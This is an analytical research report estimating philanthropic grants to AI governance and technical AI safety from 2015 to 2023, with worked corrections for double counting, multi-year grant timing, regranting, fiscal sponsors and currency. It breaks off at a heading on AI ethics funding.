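Most of the errors can be corrected without reading thousands of grants, because a small number of grants account for most of the money. McAleese's averages for Open Philanthropy, a mean of $1.67 million and a median of $257,000, imply that its $336 million went out in about 201 grants. The smaller half of these can total at most $26 million, or 8% of the money. The same calculation for the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 193 grants, with at most 18% of the money in the smaller half. Reading the larger half of both lists, roughly 200 grants, would therefore cover at least 91% of the two funders' $389 million (own arithmetic throughout).

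That would take a few days and would improve a governance estimate more than better automatic tags for the small grants would. Researchers would still have to decide what share of a large mixed grant to count.

Reading the grants can't reveal donors who are missing from the database, and these may be important for governance. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. Six others gave between $1 million and $10 million each: the investor Craig Falls, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. None of the six is among McAleese's main funds, yet together they gave CSET between $6 million and $60 million (own arithmetic). Some of that may date from after 2023, and Google.org's part is corporate giving. Policy institutes can appeal to donors with no particular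 interest in extreme risks from AI, so a compilation that starts from AI safety funders probably misses a larger share of governance funding than of technical safety funding.

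## Counting each dollar once and in the right year

Adding up even a complete list of grants doesn't give yearly spending, because some grants last for five years, some pass through several organisations that each report them, and some never reach a researcher.

### Multi-year grants

Open Philanthropy's support for CSET shows the timing problem most clearly because the grants were so large. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* describes a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre. Another $8 million followed in January 2021. Good Ventures describes it as an addition to the original support but gives no term. Open Philanthropy then added $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the same amount and dates the award to August 2021. The three grants total $101.92 million (own arithmetic).

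Counted by award date, all of this money falls in 2019 and 2021, which makes it look as if CSET had no support in 2020, 2022 or 2023. The table compares this with two ways of spreading the money evenly. The first follows the stated terms, starting each grant in the month of its award and dividing the $8 million equally between 2021 and 2023, when the original grant was due to end. The second divides the whole sum equally over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, because CSET announced in 2021 that its funding covered that period. *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives the same end date.

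| Year (own arithmetic) | Award basis | Spread over stated terms | Spread evenly to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55.0m | $11.0m | $14.6m |
| 2020 | – | $11.0m | $14.6m |
| 2021 | $46.9m | $19.1m | $14.6m |
| 2022 | – | $26.6m | $14.6m |
| 2023 | – | $26.6m | $14.6m |
| Total to 2023 | $101.9m | $94.4m | $72.8m |
| After 2023 | – | $7.6m | $29.1m |

Neither spread is right for 2019, when CSET was still hiring and probably spent much less than $11 million. For the later years, two rough checks suggest that CSET spent the money more slowly than the stated terms imply. CSET had just over 50 full-time staff in August 2021, so spending $19.1 million that year would mean roughly $380,000 per full-time employee (own arithmetic). That seems high for a policy think tank, given that Farquhar assumed $300,000 for a safety researcher at an AI company, including computing costs.

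The other way to check these estimates is to compare them with the $17.89 million that Good Ventures paid Georgetown for CSET in the year to June 2023. Spreading the grants over their stated terms gives $26.6 million for those twelve months, and the slower spread gives $14.6 million. The payment is closer to the slower spread, but it doesn't settle the question because Good Ventures may have sent more through its donor-advised fund. A reasonable estimate is that CSET had spent $73 million to $94 million from these grants by the end of 2023.

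CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, but the funder's page lists $38.92 million, and neither source explains the difference. Software that finds duplicates by matching exact amounts would count these as two grants and overstate the total by $42 million. The funder's figure is the better one to use because it comes with a date and a term.

Renewal announcements can cause a similar error. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, awarded in November 2019 for 24 months. CSET later announced an additional $3 million from Hewlett "for a total grant of $5 million over five years". The $5 million includes the original $2 million, so adding the two would count $2 million twice. Here the terms are consistent, since both the original grant and the five-year total come to $1 million a year (own arithmetic).

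### Money that passes through another funder

For money that one funder passes on to another, the rule is to count either the first giver or the last, never both.

Open Philanthropy recommended $7,783,000 over two years to EA Funds for regranting by the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Good Ventures lists another $3,150,000 for the same two funds, and its record *Effective Altruism Funds* lists $5,026,513 awarded in December 2023. None of these records shows how much each fund received. *EA Funds organisational update* confirms only that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial proportion of both funds' budgets over the previous year.

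In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million. Adding the two gives $9.77 million, which overstates the money that reached projects by 46% (own arithmetic). A researcher who counts only grants from the last giver keeps the $6.67 million and leaves out Open Philanthropy's gift. A researcher who counts only gifts from the first giver keeps the $3.1 million and adds the gifts of the fund's other donors, many of whom are private individuals.

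For governance research, it is usually better to count the last giver's grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's records describe individual projects, whereas Open Philanthropy's record lists only regranting as the purpose. The fund's grant dates are also closer to when the work was done. EA Funds could hardly have regranted much of the December 2023 money before the year ended, so most of it belongs after 2023.

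This choice leaves out what the regranter spends on its own operations. Of the $3,150,000 grant, $150,000 (4.8%, own arithmetic) was for operating expenses, which is philanthropic spending even though it paid for no research.

Open Philanthropy classified at least the first two of these grants as community building, not AI. A researcher who adds the Long-Term Future Fund's grants only to those in Open Philanthropy's AI focus area therefore happens to avoid this double count. Anyone who also searches Open Philanthropy's other areas for missing AI grants, as Herzog and colleagues did, has to remove the double count.

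The grant for the Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre appears in even more records. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million from the Future of Life Institute and named Open Philanthropy and Musk as the original donors. Two weeks later, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted the Oxford Martin School's announcement of the same £1 million. The Future of Life Institute lists the grant as $1.5 million, one of 37 grants worth about $7 million in total.

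| Record (own arithmetic for totals) | Amount | Count the first giver | Count the last giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10.0m | $10.0m | – |
| Open Philanthropy to the Future of Life Institute | $1.2m | $1.2m | – |
| Future of Life Institute to 37 projects, including the strategy centre | $7.0m | – | $7.0m |
| Oxford's announcement of the strategy centre | $1.5m | – | – |
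| Cambridge's announcement of the strategy centre | $1.5m | – | – |
| Total | $21.2m | $11.2m | $7.0m |

Adding every record gives almost twice what the donors gave and three times what the institute awarded in 2015. The two correct totals differ by $4.2 million, mainly because the institute kept about $4 million of Musk's donation for later grants. The last-giver count includes those grants in the year the institute made them.

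Farquhar, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted the strategy centre as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute, not the Future of Life Institute. He warned that he might still have counted some money twice because of regranting in the field.

Nobody can say whose dollars went to Oxford, which doesn't affect the total but is a further problem for researchers who want to rank donors. If both donors funded each of the 37 projects in proportion to their donations, Open Philanthropy supplied 16.5% of the money, including about $0.25 million of the strategy centre's grant (own arithmetic, using $6 million from Musk). But Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight projects would not have been funded without its money. If the strategy centre wasn't one of them, Musk's donation would have covered its grant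 anyway.

Spreading the money evenly across years suits the 2015 programme better than it suits CSET, because Musk required even payments. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute had to pay out his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. The institute's tax-year payments to the programme were about $2.6 million in 2015 and $2.2 million in 2016, which is consistent with that limit if Open Philanthropy's money covered the amount above $2 million each year.

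### Fiscal sponsors

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Unlike a regranter, it doesn't choose who gets the money, so the grant has only one giver. The grant should be recorded under the group that does the work.

GovAI's grants came by three routes. Open Philanthropy made its $450,000 grant of May 2020 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and its $2,537,600 grant of December 2021 through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The record of the 2023 grant lists no sponsor. Anyone grouping payments by the charity that received them would find three unrelated recipients, and adding up tax filings could count the 2021 grant twice.

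The Centre for Effective Altruism was also the sponsor for the $7,783,000 to EA Funds. Together with GovAI's grant, $10.3 million under the centre's name paid for other groups' work (own arithmetic). Classifying all of it by the centre's mission would put GovAI's grant under community building instead of governance.

A simple solution is to record the funder, the sponsor and the group in separate columns and total the money by group. The 2021 grant was for two years, so it also needs to be spread over that period. An even spread from December 2021 puts $0.11 million in 2021, $1.27 million in 2022 and $1.16 million in 2023 (own arithmetic), whereas the award basis puts the full amount in 2021, even though only a month of that year was left.

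### Grants that changed or failed

GovAI's 2023 grant doubled after its award. An earlier copy of the Open Philanthropy page, updated in March 2024, lists $1.5 million. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*, updated in July 2024, lists $3 million and an award date of May 2023. If Open Philanthropy agreed the extra $1.5 million in 2024, a count that ends in 2023 should exclude it, even though the record dates the whole grant to 2023. Excluding it would lower the total for GovAI's five grants from $6.06 million to $4.56 million (own arithmetic). Researchers should save a dated copy of any list they use.

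The total for the FTX Future Fund needs a larger correction. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the grants they had received after 11 August. Other grants may have gone unpaid because the fund closed. The amount to count is what the fund paid, minus what recipients gave back.

The fund awarded AI Impacts $250,000 for a survey on when AI will exceed human performance. If the fund had paid only half before it closed, the right figure would be $125,000. If it had paid everything and AI Impacts had later returned it all, FTX's contribution would be zero. Whoever replaced the money would then have paid for the survey, and counting both the original award and the replacement would count the survey's cost twice.

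No public list gives the amount paid and kept for every grant, so the total must be a range. The published estimates are $20 million for AI safety up to June 2022 and $32 million up to August. If both use the same definition of AI safety, the lower figure roughly allows for failed grants, because the fund had more than four months to pay those made by June. It could still be too high, because some grants may have been due in instalments and US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover older payments in some circumstances. The fund made all its grants in the nine months before the bankruptcy filing. Only the governance part of this range belongs in a governance estimate, so the uncertainty in dollars is much smaller.

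### Money that a charity keeps

The Future of Life Institute received a $665 million gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Adding it to the $90.8 million in McAleese's early spreadsheet would raise that year's total to about $756 million, 88% of it from this one gift (own arithmetic). Spending would then seem to fall sharply in 2022.

The donation wasn't tied to one research post, as a gift to endow a chair would be, so it should stay out of the spending series until the institute spends it. The $665 million is also only a valuation of cryptocurrency, whose price can change a great deal before a charity sells it.

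If the institute spent the donation evenly over 20 years and used a tenth of it for governance research, that research would receive about $3.3 million a year, or $10 million for 2021 to 2023 (own arithmetic). Both assumptions are invented, but even much faster spending would put only a small part of the $665 million in this period.

Once the institute makes grants from the donation, they appear in its own grant list, so including the donation as well would count that money twice. The institute's spending on its own staff doesn't appear in any grant list, so that figure has to come from its accounts. The same approach applies to a smaller sum, the £1 million that the Future of Humanity Institute planned to put into reserves in 2017.

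### Inflation and exchange rates

US consumer prices rose by about 29% between 2015 and 2023, and by about 19% between 2019 and 2023. In 2023 prices, the strategy centre's $1.5 million becomes about $1.9 million and CSET's first $55 million becomes about $66 million. A total for the whole period changes less because most of the money came late. If the CSET grants are spread over their stated terms, adjusting for inflation adds about 8% to the amount spent by the end of 2023 (own arithmetic). The adjustment doesn't change the governance share of AI safety funding in any single year, since it raises every category by the same percentage.

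Exchange rates matter only for the minority of grants made in pounds or euros. The Open Philanthropy database converts one grant of £584,685 to about $710,042, or $1.21 to the pound. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* reproduces a record from September 2024 that converts £240,000 to about $322,536, or $1.34. The strategy centre's 2015 grant is given as both £1 million and $1.5 million, which implies a rate of $1.50, although the pound figure is clearly rounded. Converting that grant at $1.21 would make it $1.21 million, about 19% too low (own arithmetic). Using the funder's own dollar amount, where one exists, avoids this problem. Otherwise, the rate should come from the month of the award.

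An error of $0.3 million on the strategy centre is noticeable in 2015, when the whole field spent a few million dollars. By 2021 it would be small compared with the effect of the schedule chosen for CSET, which determines whether more than $20 million falls inside or outside the period. Currency can cause larger errors by hiding duplicates, because a program that compares amounts won't match £1 million with $1.5 million even when they are the same grant. Matching therefore has to use the recipient and purpose as well, and it should be done before grants are spread over years, while each still has a single row.

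## An estimate for governance and technical safety grants, 2015 to 2023

The largest identifiable AI governance grants for 2015 to 2023 total about $144 million on the award basis (range $121 million to $168 million) and about $120 million on the spending basis (range $89 million to $151 million). About 70% of the money awarded went to one think tank, CSET at Georgetown.

These figures leave out many smaller grants, so they are closer to a minimum than a full total. We calculated the totals, shares and allocations below from the amounts in the first table, except where we cite someone else's figure.

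### The grants behind the estimate

Muehlhauser's 2020 list for Open Philanthropy includes a governance band for each grant, but the amounts are on the individual grant pages. The amounts for the two largest grants, both to CSET, come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Some later rows are payments listed in Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023, so the original awards may have been larger or made earlier.

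| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated term | Governance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre | $1.50m | 3 years | 35% to 90% |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Seven other strategy projects | $0.77m | Up to 3 years | 35% to 90% |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Asaro (liability) and Roff (weapons) | $0.25m | Up to 3 years | Over 90% |
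| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | AI Impacts | $0.03m | None | 35% to 90% |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30.00m | 3 years | 35% to 90% |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | $2.00m | None | Under 35% |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | AI Impacts | $0.10m | None | 35% to 90% |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55.00m | 5 years | Over 90% |
| 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $2.00m | 2 years | Over 90% |
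| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $0.45m | None | Over 90% |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET (January) | $8.00m | None | Over 90% |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET (August) | $38.92m | 3 years | Over 90% |
| 2021 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $3.00m | 3 years (inferred) | Over 90% |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $2.54m | 2 years | Over 90% |
| 2022–23 | Good Ventures | RAND, four payments | $26.70m | None | Under 35% |
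| 2022–23 | Good Ventures | MIT, AI and computing trends | $6.00m | None | 35% to 90% |
| 2022–23 | Good Ventures | Center for a New American Security | $1.53m | None | Over 90% |
| 2022–23 | Good Ventures | Brookings; two small GovAI grants | $0.16m | None | Over 90% |
| 2022–23 | Good Ventures | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | $0.10m | None | 35% to 90% |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Epoch AI | $6.90m | None | 35% to 90% |
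| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $3.00m | None | Over 90% |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1.17m | None | Over 90% |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI Impacts; Holtman Systems Research | $0.61m | None | 35% to 90% |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Campaign for Responsible AI | $0.25m | None | Over 90% |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Foundation for American Innovation | $0.19m | None | Under 35% |

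Muehlhauser chose the bands for the Open Philanthropy grants up to 2020. The bands for the other grants follow his precedents as closely as possible. He put AI Impacts in the middle band, so Epoch AI and the MIT project, which also study the course of AI development, go there too. The MIT grant may belong in a higher band, because Muehlhauser put a 2020 grant to MIT for a researcher named Thompson in the top band.

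The grants to RAND are the hardest to classify. Muehlhauser put the 2020 grant, which funded one researcher, in the top band, but the four later payments were for general support. He put general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute in the bottom band, so those four payments go there too, even though Open Philanthropy may have meant a much larger share of the money for AI than that band implies.

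CSET also covers more than AI. Good Ventures describes CSET's subject as security and emerging technologies, and says the 2021 funding was particularly for its work on security and AI. The Hewlett Foundation funded a programme on AI in cyber operations, covering attack, defence and the risk of accidents. Some of that work involves judging what AI systems can do, but its purpose is policy analysis, so the top band seems right.

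Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* combines two grants, totalling $1,167,513, for the forum's work on AI policy. Both are dated December 2023, so they fall just within the period.

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute because the institute passed that money on to the projects in the first three rows. It also leaves out FTX grants because nobody has published how much of each grant the recipient kept.

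### Totals on both bases

The band formula turns these amounts into low, middle and high figures. The spending basis spreads each grant evenly over its stated term, starting in the month of its award, or over two years if it has no stated term. OpenAI's money is divided equally among 2017, 2018 and 2019. The tax-return payments count as spent by the end of 2023, which slightly overstates spending. The £1 million that the Future of Humanity Institute planned to put into reserves counts as unspent.

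CSET needs separate treatment because its stated grant terms imply faster spending than the evidence supports. The low figures use a slower schedule that runs to 2025, the high figures use the stated terms, and the middle figures use the average of the two.

| Period ($m, own arithmetic) | Award: low | Middle | High | Spending: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 30.1 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 20.6 |
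| 2019 to 2021 | 98.9 | 104.4 | 109.9 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 10.3 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 35.9 | 56.3 | 78.0 |
| Total | 120.8 | 144.3 | 167.8 | 89.2 | 119.7 | 151.4 |

Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.

On the award basis, the middle figure falls from $35 million a year in 2019 to 2021 to less than $10 million a year in 2022 and 2023, but on the spending basis it rises from $16 million to $28 million a year. CSET was still using money from 2019 and 2021, so the work grew while the named awards shrank. The spending basis is the better measure of how much research took place, even though it rests on more assumptions.

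The row that includes GovAI's 2023 grant may be too high, because Open Philanthropy may not have agreed to half of that grant until 2024. If so, the middle award total falls by $1.4 million.

### What is missing

The first table covers seven of the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list, counting the 2015 gift through the projects it paid for. He put 20 of the other 30 in the top band, one in the middle and nine at the bottom. Open Philanthropy made 16 of these 30 grants in 2020.

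The 20 missing top-band grants probably don't change the total much. They would add about $5 million if each matched Open Philanthropy's median AI grant, which McAleese put at $257,000, or $9 million if each matched the $450,000 that GovAI received in 2020. The nine missing bottom-band grants are harder to judge because they include renewals for the Future of Humanity Institute, some large, but a $10 million renewal would add at most $3.5 million.

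The gap is bigger after 2020, because nobody at Open Philanthropy has published bands for those years. It is largest in 2022. McAleese's figures imply that Open Philanthropy awarded roughly $60 million in AI grants that year, but no row in the table is definitely a 2022 award. The payments to RAND, MIT and the Center for a New American Security may have been awarded in 2022, or in the year before or after.

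The table covers other funders poorly. McAleese counted about $53 million in AI safety grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of which the table includes $1 million. If a tenth of the money from that fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund went to governance, that would be $8 million or $9 million, most of it missing from the table. Manifund also draws data for its Trace database from Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and a list of Jaan Tallinn's own donations. None of these has a row in the table, so Trace is the obvious place to look for further grants, provided each is checked against the funder's record.

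The low column is therefore a minimum. The high column estimates governance spending from the named grants, assuming every recipient did as much governance work as its band allows, so total spending could exceed it.

### Governance compared with technical safety

The same funders' records include large technical grants. The largest with a confirmed duration went to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, which works on making AI systems pursue what people want. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, which was $11,955,246 over five years for research and student training.

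| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Technical projects in its grant programme | About $3.8m |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $11.96m |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $4.0m |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | EleutherAI, interpretability research | $2.6m |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | FAR AI | $0.46m |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture, for a research training programme | $0.25m |
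| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Apollo Research | $0.88m |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $0.33m |

The 2015 figure is the institute's $6.70 million in listed grants minus those for strategy, policy, outreach and ethics. Two other rows are debatable. The Center for AI Safety also does advocacy, and the evaluations team tests what AI models can do, which may be as useful to regulators as to engineers.

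CHAI and CSET are comparable because both are university centres that received five-year grants from Open Philanthropy. CHAI's grant averaged $2.4 million a year, and CSET's first grant averaged $11 million. Policy analysis is not usually the expensive part of a research field, so the difference must come from what Open Philanthropy wanted to build.

These technical grants add up to about $24 million. The search was for governance grants and found only some of the technical ones, so governance's 86% share of the combined total ($144 million for governance plus the $24 million) is meaningless. A better comparison divides a funder's governance grants by all of its AI giving. McAleese's $336 million figure for Open Philanthropy allows this, and the yearly amounts in his earlier spreadsheet allow a rough breakdown by period.

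| Period (own arithmetic) | Open Philanthropy's AI grants | Named governance part: low, middle, high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | $55m | $11m, $19m, $28m | 19%, 35%, 51% |
| 2019 to 2021 | $174m | $94m, $100m, $105m | 54%, 57%, 60% |
| 2022 to 2023 | $107m | $10m, $18m, $27m | 9%, 17%, 25% |
| Total | $336m | $115m, $137m, $160m | 34%, 41%, 48% |

This table covers only Open Philanthropy, including the Good Ventures payments, and uses the award basis. It therefore excludes Hewlett and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and restores the 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, which is in the bottom band. The amount for 2022 to 2023 is $336 million minus the amounts for earlier years. McAleese's 2021 amount may include other funders, in which case the last period should be larger and its governance share smaller. The $336 million may also exclude the RAND payments if Open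 Philanthropy filed them under another focus area.

Under the middle estimate, governance received at least 41% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so technical safety received at most 59%. The technical share is probably lower, because that 59% also includes field-building, research at OpenAI that only made AI more capable, and RAND's work on other subjects.

How much lower depends on grants that remain unsorted. Open Philanthropy gave about $184 million to the governance recipients in the first table, counting the 2015 gift and before any division into shares. It gave another $19 million to the technical recipients. That leaves $133 million unsorted. Each tenth of it that turned out to be for governance would raise governance's share by four percentage points, so if a fifth were for governance, the share would be about 49%.

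If that fifth and a tenth of the three smaller funds' giving went to governance, governance awards would total about $180 million. This figure is a guess about grants that nobody has classified, and it shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

### Did funders turn to policy after ChatGPT?

Campos and Schiff describe a movement that concentrated on technical research until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then shifted much of its focus to policy and governance. Their main example from philanthropy is Open Philanthropy, which quickly increased its grants in this area. They write about focus, which includes staff time, public attention and careers, but their claim also implies a shift in funding.

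Open Philanthropy's grants don't support the first half of the claim. More than half of the AI money it awarded from 2019 to 2021 went to governance. It gave CSET alone $102 million, or 30% of all its AI grants up to 2023, and made every CSET award more than a year before ChatGPT's release. On the award basis, governance's named share then fell.

The claim has more support if CSET is excluded. The named governance grants make up 4% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants other than those to CSET in 2019 to 2021, and 17% of its AI grants in 2022 to 2023. Part of that increase arises because 17 grants from 2019 and 2020 are missing. If the 13 of them in the top band averaged $450,000, the earlier share would be about 12%. The later share also includes payments that Open Philanthropy may have agreed to before ChatGPT's release.

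Looking only at 2023 avoids that last problem. Under the middle estimate, the grants to Epoch AI, GovAI and the Safe AI Forum account for $8.3 million of governance spending, or 18% of the $46 million that McAleese reports for Open Philanthropy that year. The named technical grants account for 16%. Almost two-thirds of the year's money is not included in either figure, so a large shift in 2023 is possible but unproven.

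GovAI's grants offer a cleaner test, because the funder and the recipient stay the same. Open Philanthropy lists two main grants to GovAI before ChatGPT, in 2020 and 2021, which average $1.0 million a year over 2020 to 2022. It gave $3.0 million in 2023, about three times that average, and $6.9 million from the start of 2024 to February 2025, roughly double the 2023 rate. GovAI had also left Oxford and had to pay for more itself, so it would have needed more money regardless of the news.

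The number of grants on Muehlhauser's list jumped in 2020, when several went to think tanks in Washington. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its release can't have caused that increase.

Open Philanthropy also had a stated reason for caution before 2022. Muehlhauser wrote that, for many policy goals, it could not tell whether success would help or do harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He illustrated the effect on a grant with a $1 million example. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

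He added that he had met this problem more often in governance than in grants for technical alignment research. A funder that reasons this way will pay for research into which policies are good before it pays anyone to promote them, which fits the emphasis on CSET and GovAI. Waiting may have become less attractive after ChatGPT, when governments started to write rules for AI whether or not funders felt ready. That explanation is plausible, but the grant records can't confirm it.

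On this evidence, Open Philanthropy was already a major funder of governance before ChatGPT, mostly through one institute, and afterwards it gave more to other governance groups. The period ends too soon to fully test for a lasting change in priorities, which would show up mainly in later grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 public AI grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, which is more than Open Philanthropy awarded in all the years to 2023.

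### Which errors matter most

Two grants account for much of the total, so it is worth recalculating it without them. "CSET" here means all five awards to the centre from Open Philanthropy and Hewlett.

| Version ($m, own arithmetic) | Award: low | Middle | High | Spending: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All named grants | 121 | 144 | 168 | 89 | 120 | 151 |
| Without CSET | 25 | 43 | 61 | 20 | 36 | 53 |
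| Without OpenAI | 110 | 126 | 141 | 79 | 101 | 124 |
| Without either | 14 | 24 | 34 | 9 | 18 | 26 |
| Governance research alone | 41 | 84 | 137 | 30 | 69 | 122 |

Excluding grants to CSET and OpenAI, the named governance grants from 2015 to 2023 total $24 million, less than Open Philanthropy awarded to OpenAI.

The last row also depends on the share of each grant's governance money that paid for research. No funder publishes this share, so the calculation reuses the same three bands. Projects that exist to produce studies, such as AI Impacts, Epoch AI, the MIT project and the university grants of 2015, are over 90% research. CSET, GovAI, RAND and the other policy institutes are in the middle band because they also train people and brief officials. Holtman Systems Research is also in the middle band because its work on standards is partly research. OpenAI, the Brookings fellowships, the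 Safe AI Forum and the Campaign for Responsible AI are under 35% research.

The OpenAI grant is in the bottom band because of what Open Philanthropy got for its money. Campos and Schiff report a long dispute over whether the grant sped up AI development. Its defenders argue that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the real effect was to give Open Philanthropy more say in OpenAI's approach to safety. If they are right, the grant bought influence, and very little of it paid for governance research.

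The possible errors rank as follows.

| Source of error | How it changes the total | Size (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting practice as research | Middle award total falls from $144m to $84m | $60m |
| Unreported donors | Five other large donors to CSET | $5m to $50m |
| Mixed institutes other than OpenAI | Width of their bands, or more if RAND's money was all for AI governance | $19m to $36m |
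| CSET | Choice between the two spending schedules | $22m |
| OpenAI | Width of its band | $17m |

Removing CSET altogether has by far the largest effect, but CSET ranks fourth here because hardly anyone would dispute that it works on AI governance. It is less clear how fast it spent the money and how much of its work on other technologies to exclude. Each ten percentage points of its governance share changes the estimate by $10.7 million. CSET also accounts for $38 million of the $60 million in the first row, so its annual breakdown between studies, briefings and training would improve the research estimate more than any other document.

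RAND matters more than its place in the bottom band suggests. If all four RAND payments were for AI governance, the middle award total would rise by $22 million, more than the width of OpenAI's band. Finding out what those payments were for would be the most useful single enquiry about the later years.

The range for unreported donors covers only the other five donors named in CSET's funding policy. Its upper end is unlikely because some of their money is corporate or may have been given after 2023. Unreported donors to other institutes would add to the total.

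These errors can't simply be added, because the research fraction applies to the amount left after applying the governance fraction. Lowering OpenAI's governance share therefore also shrinks the adjustment for practice.

### Checks against other totals

Farquhar's count of research budgets provides a check on the estimate for 2015 and 2016. His strategy line totals $2.4 million for the two years, or $1.4 million with half of both Oxford rows removed. The named grants total $0.7 million on the spending basis, so the floor captures about 30% to 50% of what governance groups spent in those years. Much of the difference comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, which had other donors. In dollars, the gap is small compared with spending after 2018.

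For CSET, the middle schedule implies spending of $20.6 million in the year to June 2023, which is reasonably close to the payment in Good Ventures' tax return (15% higher). The Hoya reported in 2021 that the third round of funding had brought CSET's total funding since 2019 to more than $100 million, which is consistent with the sum of Open Philanthropy's three awards.

Herzog and colleagues found $128 million in Open Philanthropy's AI focus area for their 2021 report. McAleese's yearly amounts up to 2020 total $139 million. The named governance grants up to 2020 make up slightly more than half of either total, so the high share for governance doesn't depend on which compiler's total is used. But both compilers used the same database, so an error in the funder's records would affect both totals.

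All of these comparisons leave out the safety teams at AI companies. McAleese guessed that four companies spent about $32 million a year on safety research, nearly all of it technical. The three main funds awarded about $80 million for AI safety in 2023. Adding the companies would raise the total to about $112 million and lower any governance share by 29%, from 30% to 21%, for example.

Company spending doesn't belong in a philanthropic estimate, but it affects how a donor should interpret the result. Technical safety researchers can also get jobs and computing power from AI companies, so similar grant totals for governance and technical safety don't mean that the two fields are equally well funded. AI companies employ policy staff as well, but nobody has published an estimate of what they cost, and much of their work consists of representing their employer. A comparison that counts company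 safety teams but not policy staff will therefore understate total spending on governance, though probably not by enough to reverse the conclusion that technical safety is better funded.

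## How AI ethics funding is measured and how it compares

Funding for AI ethics is harder to total than funding for AI governance because many of the foundations that pay for it have no AI programme. They support work on biased algorithms or facial recognition through programmes on democracy, human rights or technology, so the grants closely resemble other civil liberties grants. The figures they publish cover single initiatives, funding rounds and joint pledges, and some of these figures include money for using AI.

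### AI work inside democracy programmes

The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023) shows how hard these grants can be to find. The fund pools money from 14 foundations and at the time supported 30 civil society groups. It ran a voluntary survey of its grantees, interviewed staff at 11 European foundations, and looked up 32 more organisations in public sources.

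Few of the funders used "artificial intelligence" in their programmes or strategies, so a search for "AI" in programme names would find almost none of their work on it. Most described their subject as democracy. The Erste Foundation used "innovation", and the Sigrid Rausing Trust used headings such as "Defending Civic Space". Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations, had identified only about 23 members that worked on digital change or might be relevant to it.

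The grantees named 41 philanthropic funders, but their answers can't be converted into a funding total. The survey was confidential, and each group answered in its own format, which made the answers hard to compare. The survey also excluded groups that the fund didn't support. The count of funders probably makes the funding look more widely spread than it was, because two-thirds of the grantees received money from at least one of the fund's own partner foundations. They relied especially on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Adding the fund's grants to its partners' grant lists would count the partners' contributions to the fund twice unless those contributions are removed.

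For the United States, the fund interviewed a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation, who dated the main push by American foundations to about 2017. A smaller push followed in 2020, when several foundations responded to police killings of African Americans by funding work on bias in AI. The interviewee had since seen little movement and hardly any new funders, and thought that interest in work on bias was already fading. This is one person's view, given some months before MacArthur signed a joint pledge, but the 2017 date fits the best-documented ethics fund of the period.

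### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

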